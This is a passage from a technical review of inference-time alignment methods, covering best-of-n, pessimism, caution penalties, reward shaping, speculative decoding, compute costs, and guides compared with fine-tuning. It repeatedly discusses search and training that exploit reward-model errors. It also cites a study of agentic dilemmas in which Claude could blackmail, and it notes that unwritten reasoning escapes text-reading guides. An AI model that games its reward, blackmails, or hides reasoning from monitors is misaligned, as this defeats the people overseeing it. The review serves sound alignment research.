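With the weakest guide, OASST, best-of-n made all four generators worse, and InferenceTimePessimism avoided the damage. With the largest guide, best-of-n beat InferenceTimePessimism for all four, by a wide margin for Mistral. InferenceTimePessimism therefore protects against a weak guide but gives up the most performance when the guide is good. On one sample problem, ArmoRM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so there was no exploitation to prevent.

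The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism because its λ was tuned and best-of-n's n was not. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a well-chosen n performs about as well, as their theory predicts for answers that are simply right or wrong. They expect a larger advantage where quality is a matter of degree, such as when judging whole proofs, but a small test on open-ended instructions was too noisy to tell the methods apart.

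### When the goal is to win comparisons

Sriraman and Block explain why a well-tuned best-of-n is optimal for win rate but not for mean reward. A very rare and very valuable answer can change the mean reward a lot but hardly changes how often one system beats another, and the problems that make best-of-n suboptimal for mean reward depend on such answers. A large n can still do harm, because the bound on the loss grows in proportion to n times the guide's error rate on ordinary pairs.

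Sriraman and Block propose a simpler remedy than InferenceTimePessimism. The decoder draws n answers and returns a random one from the top 1/M by score. With M = 10, no answer becomes more than about 10 times as likely, and the guide scores the result above a fresh sample about 95 percent of the time. Raising n only makes the estimate of the top tenth more precise. Sriraman and Block construct cases in which χ² regularisation loses more win rate than this rule by an arbitrarily large factor. The rule still needs a good M, and they expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual choice where users can tune n.

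### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Both remedies limit every rare answer equally, whether or not the guide is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative. Their method, caution, lowers the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. It reverses an idea from reinforcement learning, where an agent gets a bonus for reaching states that a small network predicts badly.

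A small network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the generator. Its training needs prompts but no labels. During decoding, the squared difference between the predicted and actual activations measures how unfamiliar each candidate answer is, and the decoder subtracts a multiple of it from that answer's score. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

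Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B as the generator and OASST as the guide, and trained the predictor only on answers to GSM8K training problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
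| Both | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and also raised the peak. But the penalty alone beat the reward model on all three benchmarks, and on the two harder ones it also beat the combination of the two. A rule that prefers typical answers was thus a better guide than the reward model, which is as much evidence of OASST's weakness on these tasks as of the value of caution. Format may explain part of the gain. In one example, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and wrong and lacked the required final line, and adding the penalty dropped it to 996th. A comparison with majority voting, which also favours typical answers, would help show what the predictor adds.

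Predicting the reward model's activations gave 81.0 percent on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 74.9 percent for predicting a randomly initialised network's outputs at the same penalty weight. A larger predictor reproduced the activations more accurately but selected slightly worse answers, probably because it also learned to predict unfamiliar activations.

Caution assumes that the guide errs on unfamiliar answers. The supporting theorem builds this in by assuming that the true reward depends on only a few features of an answer and that the guide can be wrong only about the others. If the generator often repeats a popular misconception and the guide overrates it, the penalty stays low because the answer looks familiar. An unusual but correct solution gets a high penalty because it looks unfamiliar.

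### Combining several guides

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, for example by taking the average or the lowest. This helps if the models make different mistakes. In the earlier example, where true reward and error are independent and equally variable, half of each extra point of score is true reward. Averaging five models with independent errors raises that share to 83 percent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share rises only to 63 percent, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67 percent.

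Guides trained on the same preference data tend to share errors, such as a preference for long answers. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of guides does not help when all of them overrate the same answer. Yu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Eisenstein and others that ensembles reduce exploitation but do not eliminate it. They also object to the expense, since developers usually train only one reward model for a given domain.

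### Shaping the reward before using it

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* changes the scores before they reach the decoder. It treats the problem as a Stackelberg game in which the reward provider first commits to a reward between 0 and a bound B, and the decoder responds with the tilted distribution for that reward. The provider aims to maximize mean user utility under that distribution, and the reward it chooses can differ from the user's utility.

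In the paper's example, a generator gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2, respectively. Tilting by these values at λ = 1 raises the neutral answer's probability only to 0.23. Replacing them with rewards of 0 and 3 raises it to 0.69. With only two answers, this replacement has the same effect as keeping the original values and raising λ from 1 to 3.

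With more answers, the optimal reward is B for answers whose utility is above a threshold and 0 for those below it. Raising one answer's reward takes probability from all the others, which helps exactly when that answer's utility is above the current average. The threshold therefore equals the mean utility of the steered output and differs between prompts. The practical version estimates the threshold from ten sampled answers and replaces the jump from 0 to B with a smooth curve.

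Shaping raised the average reward in all six comparisons with unshaped guidance, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 with ARGS and from 3.10 to 3.37 with a value model on the same prompts. GPT-4 rated the shaped answers as equal or better 66.8 percent of the time on average. This figure counts ties as wins, so two identical systems would also score above 50 percent.

The theory assumes that the learned reward is the user's real utility, so it doesn't account for errors in the guide. The protection against exploitation comes from B, which limits the divergence to λB nats. As a useful side effect, the threshold keeps a wildly overrated answer from getting more reward than one slightly above the threshold. But any bad answer that the guide scores above the threshold still gets nearly the full B. The paper reports that the method tolerates noise in the reward model, though random noise is a milder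 test than a consistent bias that a search can exploit.

### Which rewards finite data can teach

All these results start from an already trained guide. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, ask when finite data is enough to learn to select good answers. In their setting, an unknown rule from a known class determines whether each answer is acceptable. The generator gives an acceptable answer with probability at least γ on essentially every prompt. The learner trains on prompts with several labelled answers each, and must then pick an acceptable answer from a batch of k for a new prompt.

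Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible exactly when a quantity they call the alignment dimension is finite. Its definition uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each pair, one answer is labeled acceptable and the other unacceptable, so d pairs can be labeled in 2^d ways. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which there are d pairs such that the class contains a matching rule for every labeling. Labels for some of these pairs then give no information about the rest.

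Selecting an acceptable answer can be much easier than scoring answers accurately. Suppose each prompt has two possible answers. The first is always acceptable, and the second may or may not be. A learner cannot determine from any finite sample which second answers are acceptable on new prompts. But it can choose the first answer whenever it is in the batch and the second otherwise. If the batch contains only the second answer, that answer must be acceptable as long as the batch contains an acceptable answer. The alignment dimension is 0, and the learner needs no training data.

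Standard approaches fail in other examples. In one, the answers to each prompt are numbered, and those up to an unknown limit are acceptable. Learning a yes-or-no reward and then optimising it fails on new prompts, although choosing the lowest-numbered answer always works if the batch contains an acceptable one. A graded score that falls as the number rises would solve this case, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether graded rewards suffice in general. Pessimism, which accepts an answer only if every rule consistent with the data accepts it, fails in a variant of the two-answer example where the answers' roles are reversed on one unknown prompt. On any new prompt, some consistent rule rejects the first answer and another rejects the second, so a pessimistic learner cannot return either.

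A tournament is the method that always works. The learner trains a comparator on pairs of one acceptable and one unacceptable answer, uses it to compare every pair of answers in the new batch, and returns the answer with the most wins. If the batch has b unacceptable answers and the comparator judges every mixed pair correctly, each acceptable answer wins at least b times and each unacceptable one wins at most b − 1 times.

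The proof requires a very accurate comparator. For γ = 0.1 and a failure rate of 5 percent, it uses a batch of 37 answers, or 666 pairs. To keep the chance of any error among these pairs below 2.5 percent, the comparator can misjudge only about one pair in 27,000. The required number of training prompts grows roughly as k² times the alignment dimension, where k is the batch size, so a larger batch needs a better comparator and more data.

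The theorem covers accept-or-reject labels, such as those from unit tests or checked mathematical answers, but not yet the usual form of human feedback, in which people say only which of two answers they prefer. It also assumes that the true rule is in the class, and it gives no estimate of the alignment dimension for a neural reward model.

### Average error and the answers a search finds

The guarantees for mean reward describe the guide by one number, ε, but guides with the same ε can behave very differently. One guide with ε = 0.02 might be wrong by exactly 0.02 on every answer. Best-of-n then returns an answer within 0.04 of the best candidate, however large n is. The guide that gives a perfect score to one worthless answer in 2,500 also has ε = 0.02, and best-of-2,500 with it returns a worthless answer most of the time.

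An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish the second guide from a perfect one. A tester would have to judge about 7,500 of the generator's answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one of the guide's errors. The problem would show up almost at once if the tester instead judged the answers returned by best-of-2,500, because about 63 percent of them would be worthless.

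## What steering costs in computation

Fine-tuning a generator takes computation once, while a guide takes computation for every answer. The number of arithmetic operations measures the total work, but not how long a user waits, because processors can do much of the work in parallel. It also doesn't measure the memory needed to hold the models and all the candidate answers.

### Operations per answer

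A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, for each token it reads or writes. A language model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations (2 × 70 billion × 1,000) to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. A value model with 7 billion parameters needs a tenth as many to read the answer once.

| Method | Operations (10^15) | Relative to plain decoding |
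|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 0.14 | 1 |
| Token guidance, whole vocabulary scored in one pass | 0.154 | 1.1 |
| Token guidance, 10 candidates scored separately | 0.28 | 2 |
| Best-of-16 | 2.46 | 17.6 |
| Blockwise guidance, 16 candidates per block | 2.46 | 17.6 |

In best-of-16, the generator produces 16 answers and the guide processes them all, which takes 17.6 times the operations of plain decoding (16 for the generator and 1.6 for the guide). Blockwise guidance with 16 candidates per block takes just as many, because the generator still produces 16 versions of every part of the answer and the decoder discards 15 of them. It saves operations only when fewer candidates are enough. In Mudgal and colleagues' length test, six candidates per block matched best-of-50. With the model sizes used here, that would reduce the operations from 55 times those of plain decoding to 6.6 times.

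Token guidance takes less computation because the generator writes only one answer. Sparse steering, which skips the guide at some tokens, saves little when a one-pass guide adds only 10 percent to the computation.

The estimate leaves out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, attention adds about 1 percent at the 1,000th token and about 15 percent at the 16,384th, by the formula Wang and colleagues use.

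The estimate also assumes that both models cache their intermediate results, so they process each token only once. If the guide reprocessed the whole prefix for each of 10 candidates at every step, it would process about 5 million tokens per answer. Total computation would then be about 500 times that of plain decoding, instead of twice.

Steering can require further computation if the guide and the generator have different vocabularies. The guide then cannot directly score the generator's next tokens in one pass. Adding a candidate token can also change how the guide tokenizes the end of the prefix, so the guide has to process that part again.

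### Waiting time, throughput and memory

To generate one token, a processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. With only a few candidates, fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, so the processor can extend several candidates in nearly the same time as one. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) point out in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* that the waiting time for best-of-n therefore hardly depends on n, as long as the hardware can hold all the candidates.

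In practice, using more candidates takes somewhat longer. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, timed soft best-of-n applied separately to each step of a mathematical solution. Going from 4 to 16 candidates made each step take 1.6 times as long with a 7-billion-parameter generator (0.94 seconds, up from 0.57) and 2.2 times as long with a 14-billion-parameter one (1.82 seconds, up from 0.83).

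This spare capacity exists only while the hardware is lightly loaded. A busy service already fills its processors with other users' requests, and 16 candidates for one user use as much capacity as 16 ordinary answers. Throughput, the number of answers the service completes per hour, then falls roughly in proportion to the added operations, even if each user waits only a little longer.

Memory is another limit. At two bytes per weight, the 70-billion-parameter generator takes 140 gigabytes and the guide another 14. The cache grows with the number and length of the candidates. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, which used generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters, one 80-gigabyte processor could hold at most 120 complete answers. Best-of-480 therefore needed either four processors or four rounds on one, which took four times as long.

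Blockwise guidance can also display text sooner than best-of-n, which the operation count does not show. With blocks of 32 tokens, the first block is ready once the generator has written 32 tokens for each candidate and the guide has scored them, while best-of-n here takes about as long as generating 1,000 tokens before it can show anything. The full answer arrives no sooner with blocks, and the roughly 30 pauses for scoring may delay it. Beam search that keeps several partial answers loses the advantage, because any of them could still be the one returned.

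### Scoring every next token at once

Token guidance has to run the guide before choosing each token, so decoding speed depends on how the guide scores candidates. FaRMA, Rashid and colleagues' 2025 guide, outputs a value for every possible next token in one pass, as Mudgal and colleagues' guide does. An ordinary reward model needs a separate call for each candidate.

The design also makes FaRMA practical to train. To learn the best-completion value, FaRMA needs the highest value among all one-token extensions of a prefix. Finding that maximum would take tens of thousands of calls to an ordinary reward model, but it takes only one call to FaRMA. Training alternates between this target and the usual loss on pairs of finished answers.

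Rashid and colleagues timed the methods on 100 summaries, using a guide the same size as the generator. Plain decoding took 2 minutes, FaRMA took 5, and methods that scored ten candidates separately took 29 to 32. FaRMA called the guide about 53 times per summary, and the other methods called it about 600 times. For models of equal size, the operation count predicts that FaRMA will take 2 times as long as plain decoding and the others 11 times as long. The measured ratios were 2.5 and about 15, so the count ranked the methods correctly but underestimated the delay.

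The 29-minute figure was for expected-reward guidance, which Rashid and colleagues ran with separate calls. Mudgal and colleagues' one-pass version should take about as long as FaRMA.

A smaller guide reduced the time further but improved the answers less. On 50 dialogue prompts, plain decoding took 2 minutes, while FaRMA took 5 minutes with a guide as large as the generator and 3 minutes with a guide half that size. The larger guide raised the average reward by 0.62 and the smaller one by 0.23.

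### Stopping poor candidates early

Best-of-n uses as much computation on poor candidates as on good ones. Suppose the decoder starts with 16 candidates and drops the lower-scoring half after 250, 500 and 750 tokens. The generator then writes 250 × (16 + 8 + 4 + 2) = 7,500 tokens instead of 16,000, and total computation falls from 17.6 to 8.25 times that of plain decoding. This preserves quality only if the candidate that best-of-n would have chosen survives every cut.

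Sun and colleagues' method, speculative rejection, chooses the times to cut according to available memory:

1. The generator starts so many answers that they could not all fit in memory when finished.
2. When memory is nearly full, an ordinary reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the decoder drops a fixed share of them with the lowest scores.
3. The generator continues the rest, and the decoder makes further cuts whenever memory fills up again.
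4. The decoder returns the finished answer with the highest score.

Best-of-n leaves much of the memory unused at the start, when all the answers are short. Speculative rejection uses that space to start more answers.

In one example with 1,000 answers, the scores after 256 tokens correlated well with the final scores. Stopping every answer that scored below the eventual winner at that point would have saved about 85 percent of the tokens, but a real decoder couldn't apply this rule because the winner's score isn't known in advance. Sun and colleagues suggest that a value model would make early stopping more accurate.

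With Llama 3 8B and one of the reward models, speculative rejection on one processor reached a reward that best-of-n needed 16 to 32 processors to match in similar time. The gain was smaller with the instruction-tuned Llama, whose shorter answers left less opportunity to reject candidates partway through. Some of speculative rejection's advantage comes from software, because Sun and colleagues wrote an efficient system for their own method but ran best-of-n with a standard library function, which they acknowledge was inefficient for one of the generators.

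GPT-4 Turbo compared answers from speculative rejection and best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. With Mistral 7B as the generator, speculative rejection won 69 percent of its comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 76 percent. With Llama 3 8B, speculative rejection won 74 percent and best-of-3,840 won 59 percent. Speculative rejection therefore does not simply reproduce best-of-n with less computation.

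*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to save tokens by retrying one segment at a time. The generator writes until the next token is uncertain, which often marks the start of a new idea, or until the segment reaches a limit such as 32 tokens. An ordinary reward model then scores the text so far. The decoder keeps the segment if the score r is at least the current threshold τ. If r is lower, the decoder keeps the segment with probability exp(λ(r − τ)), and otherwise the generator writes another. The threshold rises steadily towards a target score as the answer gets longer.

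Cascade reward sampling took 75.8 minutes to produce 100 answers with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 234.7 minutes for best-of-20. With a Mistral model of the same size, the times were 48.4 and 236.7 minutes. On Llama, cascade reward sampling generated about 830 tokens per answer instead of 2,560, but it called the reward model about 40 times instead of 20.

Cascade sampling generates fewer tokens than best-of-20, but the time it saves probably depends on how Li and colleagues ran best-of-20. Best-of-20 took 234.7 minutes for 100 prompts, or about 0.055 seconds for each of the 2,560 tokens per prompt, which is close to cascade sampling's time per token. This suggests that the generator wrote the 20 candidates one after another. Writing them in parallel could have taken as little as 12 minutes, less than cascade sampling took. Cascade sampling is harder to run in parallel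 because segments end at different points, and Li and colleagues list this as an open problem.

The target score also makes the running time hard to predict. In Rashid and colleagues' summarisation test, cascade sampling took 17 minutes and reached a reward of 1.73 with a low target. A high target raised the reward to 2.60 but took 78 minutes. In the dialogue test, raising the target from 4.25 to 8.5 increased the time from 50 to 110 minutes without improving the reward.

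### Letting a smaller model write the drafts

In ordinary speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This saves time because a large model can process many tokens in parallel but has to generate them one at a time. The rule for accepting tokens preserves the large model's output distribution exactly.

In *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead use a process reward model to decide which of the draft model's steps to keep. The draft model writes one reasoning step, and the reward model scores it from 0 to 1. The decoder keeps the step if the score is at least 0.7, and otherwise the large model writes a replacement. The output no longer follows the large model's distribution, but the large model does not have to replace a good step just because its own wording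 would differ.

With a 7-billion-parameter draft model and reward model and a 72-billion-parameter large model, the method solved 88.0 percent of the problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. The large model alone solved 85.6 percent and took nearly 4.4 times as many operations as the method. Majority voting over 64 answers from the 7-billion-parameter model also reached 88.0 percent, but by the two-operation rule it takes about six times as many operations as one answer from the large model.

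The figure of 4.4 is probably too high. Before the large model can replace a step, it has to read the steps that the draft model wrote, which takes as many operations as writing them would have. The draft model and the reward model also each process every token, which alone limits the saving to about 5.1 times. A saving of 4.4 times leaves almost no computation for the large model's reading, so the count probably omits it. The large model does no work on answers whose steps all pass, which made up 48 percent of answers in a test with smaller models.

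The approach worked less well on open-ended instructions, where Liao and colleagues had to use a reward model trained on finished answers. The small model alone won 7.1 percent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, the two models together won 18.9 percent, and the large model alone won 24.5 percent.

Geuter and colleagues' method, guided speculative inference, aims at the large model's tilted distribution. The small model writes n drafts of each step, and each draft y gets the adjusted score

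r(x, y) + (1/λ) · ln( π_ref(y | x) / π_small(y | x) )

where π_ref is the large model and π_small the small one. The decoder then samples a draft with probability proportional to exp(λ × adjusted score), which equals exp(λr) · π_ref/π_small. Since the drafts come from π_small, the small model's probabilities cancel, and with enough drafts the result approaches π_ref · exp(λr), rescaled. If the chosen draft's adjusted score is below 0.5, the large model writes n versions of the step itself and soft best-of-n chooses among them.

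Guided speculative inference took 1.21 seconds per step when a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 drafts, with a 14-billion-parameter large model and a 7-billion-parameter guide. That was a third less than the 1.82 seconds for soft best-of-16 with the large model. But the large model still had to read every draft to compute the draft's probability, and by the two-operation rule, guided speculative inference used about 17 percent more operations per step. Its answers also had slightly more steps, and total time fell by at most 28 percent across the tests.

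The guide took a significant share of the running time, so a smaller guide would save more time. In the same tests, Liao and colleagues' method was even faster, but it was only about as accurate as soft best-of-n with the small model alone. It kept 95 to 98 percent of the small model's steps, and much of its speed in these tests came from rarely using the large model.

### When fine-tuning becomes cheaper

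Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the predictions and four to work out how to change the weights. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter generator on one billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 70 billion × 1 billion, or 4.2 × 10^20, operations. The tuned model then uses the same amount of computation to write answers as plain decoding.

Best-of-16 adds 2.3 × 10^15 operations to each answer, so after about 180,000 answers it has added as much computation as the training run used. Scoring 10 candidates per token adds that much after 3 million answers, and one-pass token guidance after 30 million. A service that gives a million answers a day would reach that amount in a few hours with best-of-16 and in a month with one-pass guidance. These answer counts are proportional to the amount of training, so with 100 million training tokens each would be a tenth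 as large.

The training figure leaves out much of the work in reinforcement learning. If the model first writes its own training answers and a frozen copy then computes their probabilities, the count rises from 6 to 10 operations per parameter per token, and the break-even point for best-of-16 moves to about 300,000 answers. PPO also trains a critic, and finding good settings can take several runs. Mudgal and colleagues repeated PPO, DPO and IPO training with different penalties to get different amounts of drift, whereas the strength of a guide can be changed without retraining.

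A new value model has to be trained, whereas best-of-n can often use an existing reward model. Training a 7-billion-parameter value model on one billion tokens would take a tenth of the operations needed to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter generator on the same text. In practice, value models can need far more data. Wang and colleagues trained their 1.5-billion-parameter value model for five passes over 35.7 billion tokens, which took 128 processors a full day. At six operations per parameter per token, that is 1.6 × 10^21 operations, nearly four times as many as fine-tuning the generator on one billion tokens.

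The same number of operations can also take different amounts of processor time. Training keeps the processor's arithmetic units busier than generating one token at a time does, so an operation usually takes more processor time in plain decoding than in training. On a lightly loaded machine, the extra candidates in best-of-n can use otherwise idle capacity, so they add less processor time than you would expect from the operation count.

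Rashid and colleagues compared FaRMA with DPO fine-tuning on summarization, using a guide and a generator of equal size. Fine-tuning took less computation in both training and generation. FaRMA trained for 70 minutes on four processors, or 280 processor-minutes, while DPO trained for 150 minutes on one processor of the same type. DPO used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. The DPO-tuned model then wrote 100 summaries in 2 minutes, compared with 5 for FaRMA, and its average reward was about the same (2.08 compared with 2.05).

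## Values in a separate guide compared with values in the weights

In Rashid and colleagues' test, DPO fine-tuning earned about the same reward as a guide and took less computation. A developer who still prefers a guide needs other reasons. The usual case for keeping values outside the generator combines four claims:

- People can replace, inspect and recombine guides without retraining the generator.
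- A guide can represent the values that people want.
- The decoder applies the guide to every output.
- The steered generator stays as capable as it was.

If all four claims were true, a developer could change a system's goals without affecting its capabilities. In practice, whether each claim is true depends on the kind of guide and on who runs the generator.

### Changing values without retraining

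Einbinder and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can damage existing alignment, and that developers have to repeat it whenever the objective or the base model changes.

With guides, changing the objective can be as simple as changing one number. Chittepu and colleagues use a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The developer sets a budget, which is the highest acceptable average cost, and wants the most helpful answers within it. Their method, Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), replaces the two scores with a single one, reward − w × cost, and finds the weight w as follows:

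1. The generator writes several answers to each of a set of calibration prompts, and both models score them.
2. For a trial value of w, a program estimates the average cost of the distribution tilted by the combined score.
3. If the average cost is over budget, the program raises w. Otherwise it lowers w, and it repeats the estimate until cost and budget match.

The search is reliable because the average cost never rises with w, since its slope is −λ times the variance of the cost among the tilted answers. Chittepu and colleagues used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each. As a precaution, they repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data, which took about two minutes, and used a value of w near the top of the resulting range. Changing the budget requires only a new search, whereas Safe-RLHF, which trains the generator itself under a budget of this kind, would need a new training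 run.

The weight does not carry over to other generators, though. It was 0.6 for a Llama model and 2.0 for a Qwen model of similar size, and the two models needed different budgets because their unsteered answers differed in cost. Value models can be even harder to reuse with another generator. Einbinder and colleagues' guide is a small network that reads the generator's internal activations, so it works only with that generator. A reward model that reads finished text can score any generator's answers, and Mudgal and colleagues' value models also worked with larger generators from the same family.

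A guide is easier to inspect than values spread through a generator's weights, because a tester can give it any text and see the score. But the score comes without reasons, and the text may leave out relevant information. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A guide that reads only text cannot score reasoning that the generator never writes down. A guide that reads internal activations might be able to, but it would fit only one generator, so developers may have to choose between access to unwritten reasoning and a guide they can easily use with other generators.

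Retraining may also be less of a burden than the argument assumes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, each new model still needs its own training run, because only the method carries over.

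### Whether a score can represent the values

A guide reduces everything people care about to one number, which can hide important differences. LARA's budget limits only the average harm score across answers. An average of 0.01 could mean slight harm in every answer or severe harm in one answer in a hundred. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on the average can miss rare but severe failures.

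A guide can also be wrong about a whole type of situation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude works as an agent and can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. To choose examples of good behaviour for training, they tried the preference model from Claude's reinforcement learning, but it worked worse than a language model instructed to reject unethical actions. They believe the preference model, like Claude at the time, was poorly calibrated about how to behave in such situations.

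Reinforcement learning uses the same scores as a guide, so it inherits the same errors. But training can also use material that a score cannot convey, such as documents that explain why some actions are better than others. If the guide is a language model with written instructions, the values are at least stated in words, but the generator still receives only a choice between pieces of its own text.

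### Safety and lost helpfulness

Removing the guide restores the original generator, but while it is in use, steered answers may be worse than unsteered ones. Any steering can spoil an answer that was already fine, and Einbinder and colleagues designed value-filtered decoding to limit how often this happens.

The decoder samples tokens from the generator but rejects any token that would bring the value, here the predicted chance of a safe answer, below a threshold c. The remaining tokens keep their relative probabilities. In practice, the decoder draws a batch of candidate tokens and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does. If the values are exact and some token always passes, filtering never lowers the chance of a safe answer, because removing the lowest-valued tokens can only raise the average value of the rest.

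The limit on unnecessary changes comes from the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V. Among answers that will turn out safe, the average of these odds does not rise as the text gets longer. By a standard inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind ever reaches L times its starting value with a probability of at most 1/L. The value falls below c only when the odds exceed (1 − c)/c. Averaged over prompts, this gives

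share of safe answers disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) × (unsafe answers / safe answers)

where the last ratio describes the unguided generator. If 84 percent of its answers are safe, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 19 percent of them, and a threshold of 0.2 at most 5 percent. For the toy generator, with only 35 percent good answers, the bound at c = 0.5 is above 1 and promises nothing. That threshold would forbid the opening A, with which 57 percent of its good answers begin. The filter is therefore best suited to a generator that is already mostly safe.

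The proof holds only if the values are exact. For a learned guide, Einbinder and colleagues use a separate sample of safe answers to set the threshold, so that the filter disturbs at most a chosen share of them. The table shows the percentage of harmless answers on three sets of prompts, with the chosen share in the last column.

| Prompts | Generator alone | Token reweighting | Value filter | Safe answers the filter may disturb |
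|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.0 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 45 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0 | 79.5 | 93.5 | 85 |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 88.5 | 92.5 | 65 |

These tests allowed the filter to alter about half or more of the safe answers, so it was not limited to rare intervention. The table shows token reweighting at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting Einbinder and colleagues tried, so it does not compare the two methods at their best. Across a range of settings, the filter's answers stayed closer to the generator's own at a given level of safety. The filter's trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as that of the other guided methods, and sometimes better.

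The same Llama model labelled the guide's training answers and judged the final results, so part of the measured gain may appear only in that model's scores. Adding random errors twice as large as the normal variation in the values did not lower harmlessness on HH-RLHF, which was 94.5 percent with the errors. Einbinder and colleagues see this as robustness, but it could also mean that accurate values contributed little on those prompts. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same errors lowered harmlessness from 93.5 to 87.5 percent.

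Chittepu and colleagues found a clearer loss of helpfulness with guides that act on tokens. They compared guided versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two fine-tuned versions, and scored the answers with two separate models. Best-of-20 with LARA's score was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO that takes safety into account, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. The token-level guides, ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q, made the answers more harmless but less helpful than the generator's own.

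When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, the fine-tuned models again did best, and changing w made little difference to best-of-20. GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, while the scores from the two scoring models correlated at 0.13. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini merged helpfulness and harmlessness into a general impression of quality, which would hide the effect of trading one for the other. They therefore prefer the scoring models, but it is uncertain how much of the trade-off a human reader would notice.

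### Missing guides and missing answers

A guide affects only the copies of the generator that run with it. If a developer publishes the weights, or someone steals them, anyone who has them can run the generator alone. An operator may also switch the guide off to save computation. Users can't remove the guide when a company serves the model on its own machines, because the company controls the decoder. Trained values are part of every copy of the weights, although further fine-tuning can damage them. Removing them requires a training run, whereas anyone running the generator can simply leave out the guide.

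Selection also cannot produce answers that the generator never writes. The table shows this limit in LARA's calibration results for best-of-20 with the Llama model, where a lower cost score means safer answers.

| Budget for average cost | Weight w | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
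| −5.00 | none | out of reach |

Going from −4.25 to −4.50 takes ten times the weight, and no weight is large enough to reach −5.00. The slope formula shows that raising w further has little effect once nearly all the selected answers are among the safest the generator offers, because their costs barely vary. At a weight of 17, helpfulness also has almost no effect on the score.

Drawing more samples from the generator would relax the limit somewhat. Proxy tuning can go further, and has taught a generator a new answer format. Reinforcement learning also starts with what the generator happens to write, but each update makes successful answers more common, so later rounds have more of them to learn from.

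### Training can overoptimise too

A model tuned to follow the desired values does not need a separate guide during decoding. This avoids the guide's extra computation and the risk that someone runs the model without it. However, the model can still learn to exploit flaws in its training objective, even when training uses no separate reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO, IPO and the similar method SLiC. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven penalty strengths for each. They used GPT-4 to compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. As the penalty weakened and the models drifted further from their starting point, win rates rose and then fell. Some models performed best after only a quarter of one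 pass through the data.

The decline followed a law that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning:

gain = d(α − β ln d), with d = √KL

A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The smallest models declined soonest, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. A penalty on length changed the trade-off but did not prevent the decline, so exploiting a preference for long answers was not the only cause.

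These methods have no reward model to exploit, so Rafailov and colleagues look for the cause in the training loss, which depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely at first, and two people disagree about which of the first two is better. The loss is then lowest whenever the first two answers have equal probability. A model can minimize it by giving each of them 50 percent, or by giving each 0.5 percent and the third answer, which nobody has rated, 99 percent.

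Best-of-n cannot fail in quite this way, because it makes no answer more than n times as likely as before. Since the n samples seldom include unlikely answers, the guide often misses rare good ones, but it also has fewer chances to pick strange ones.

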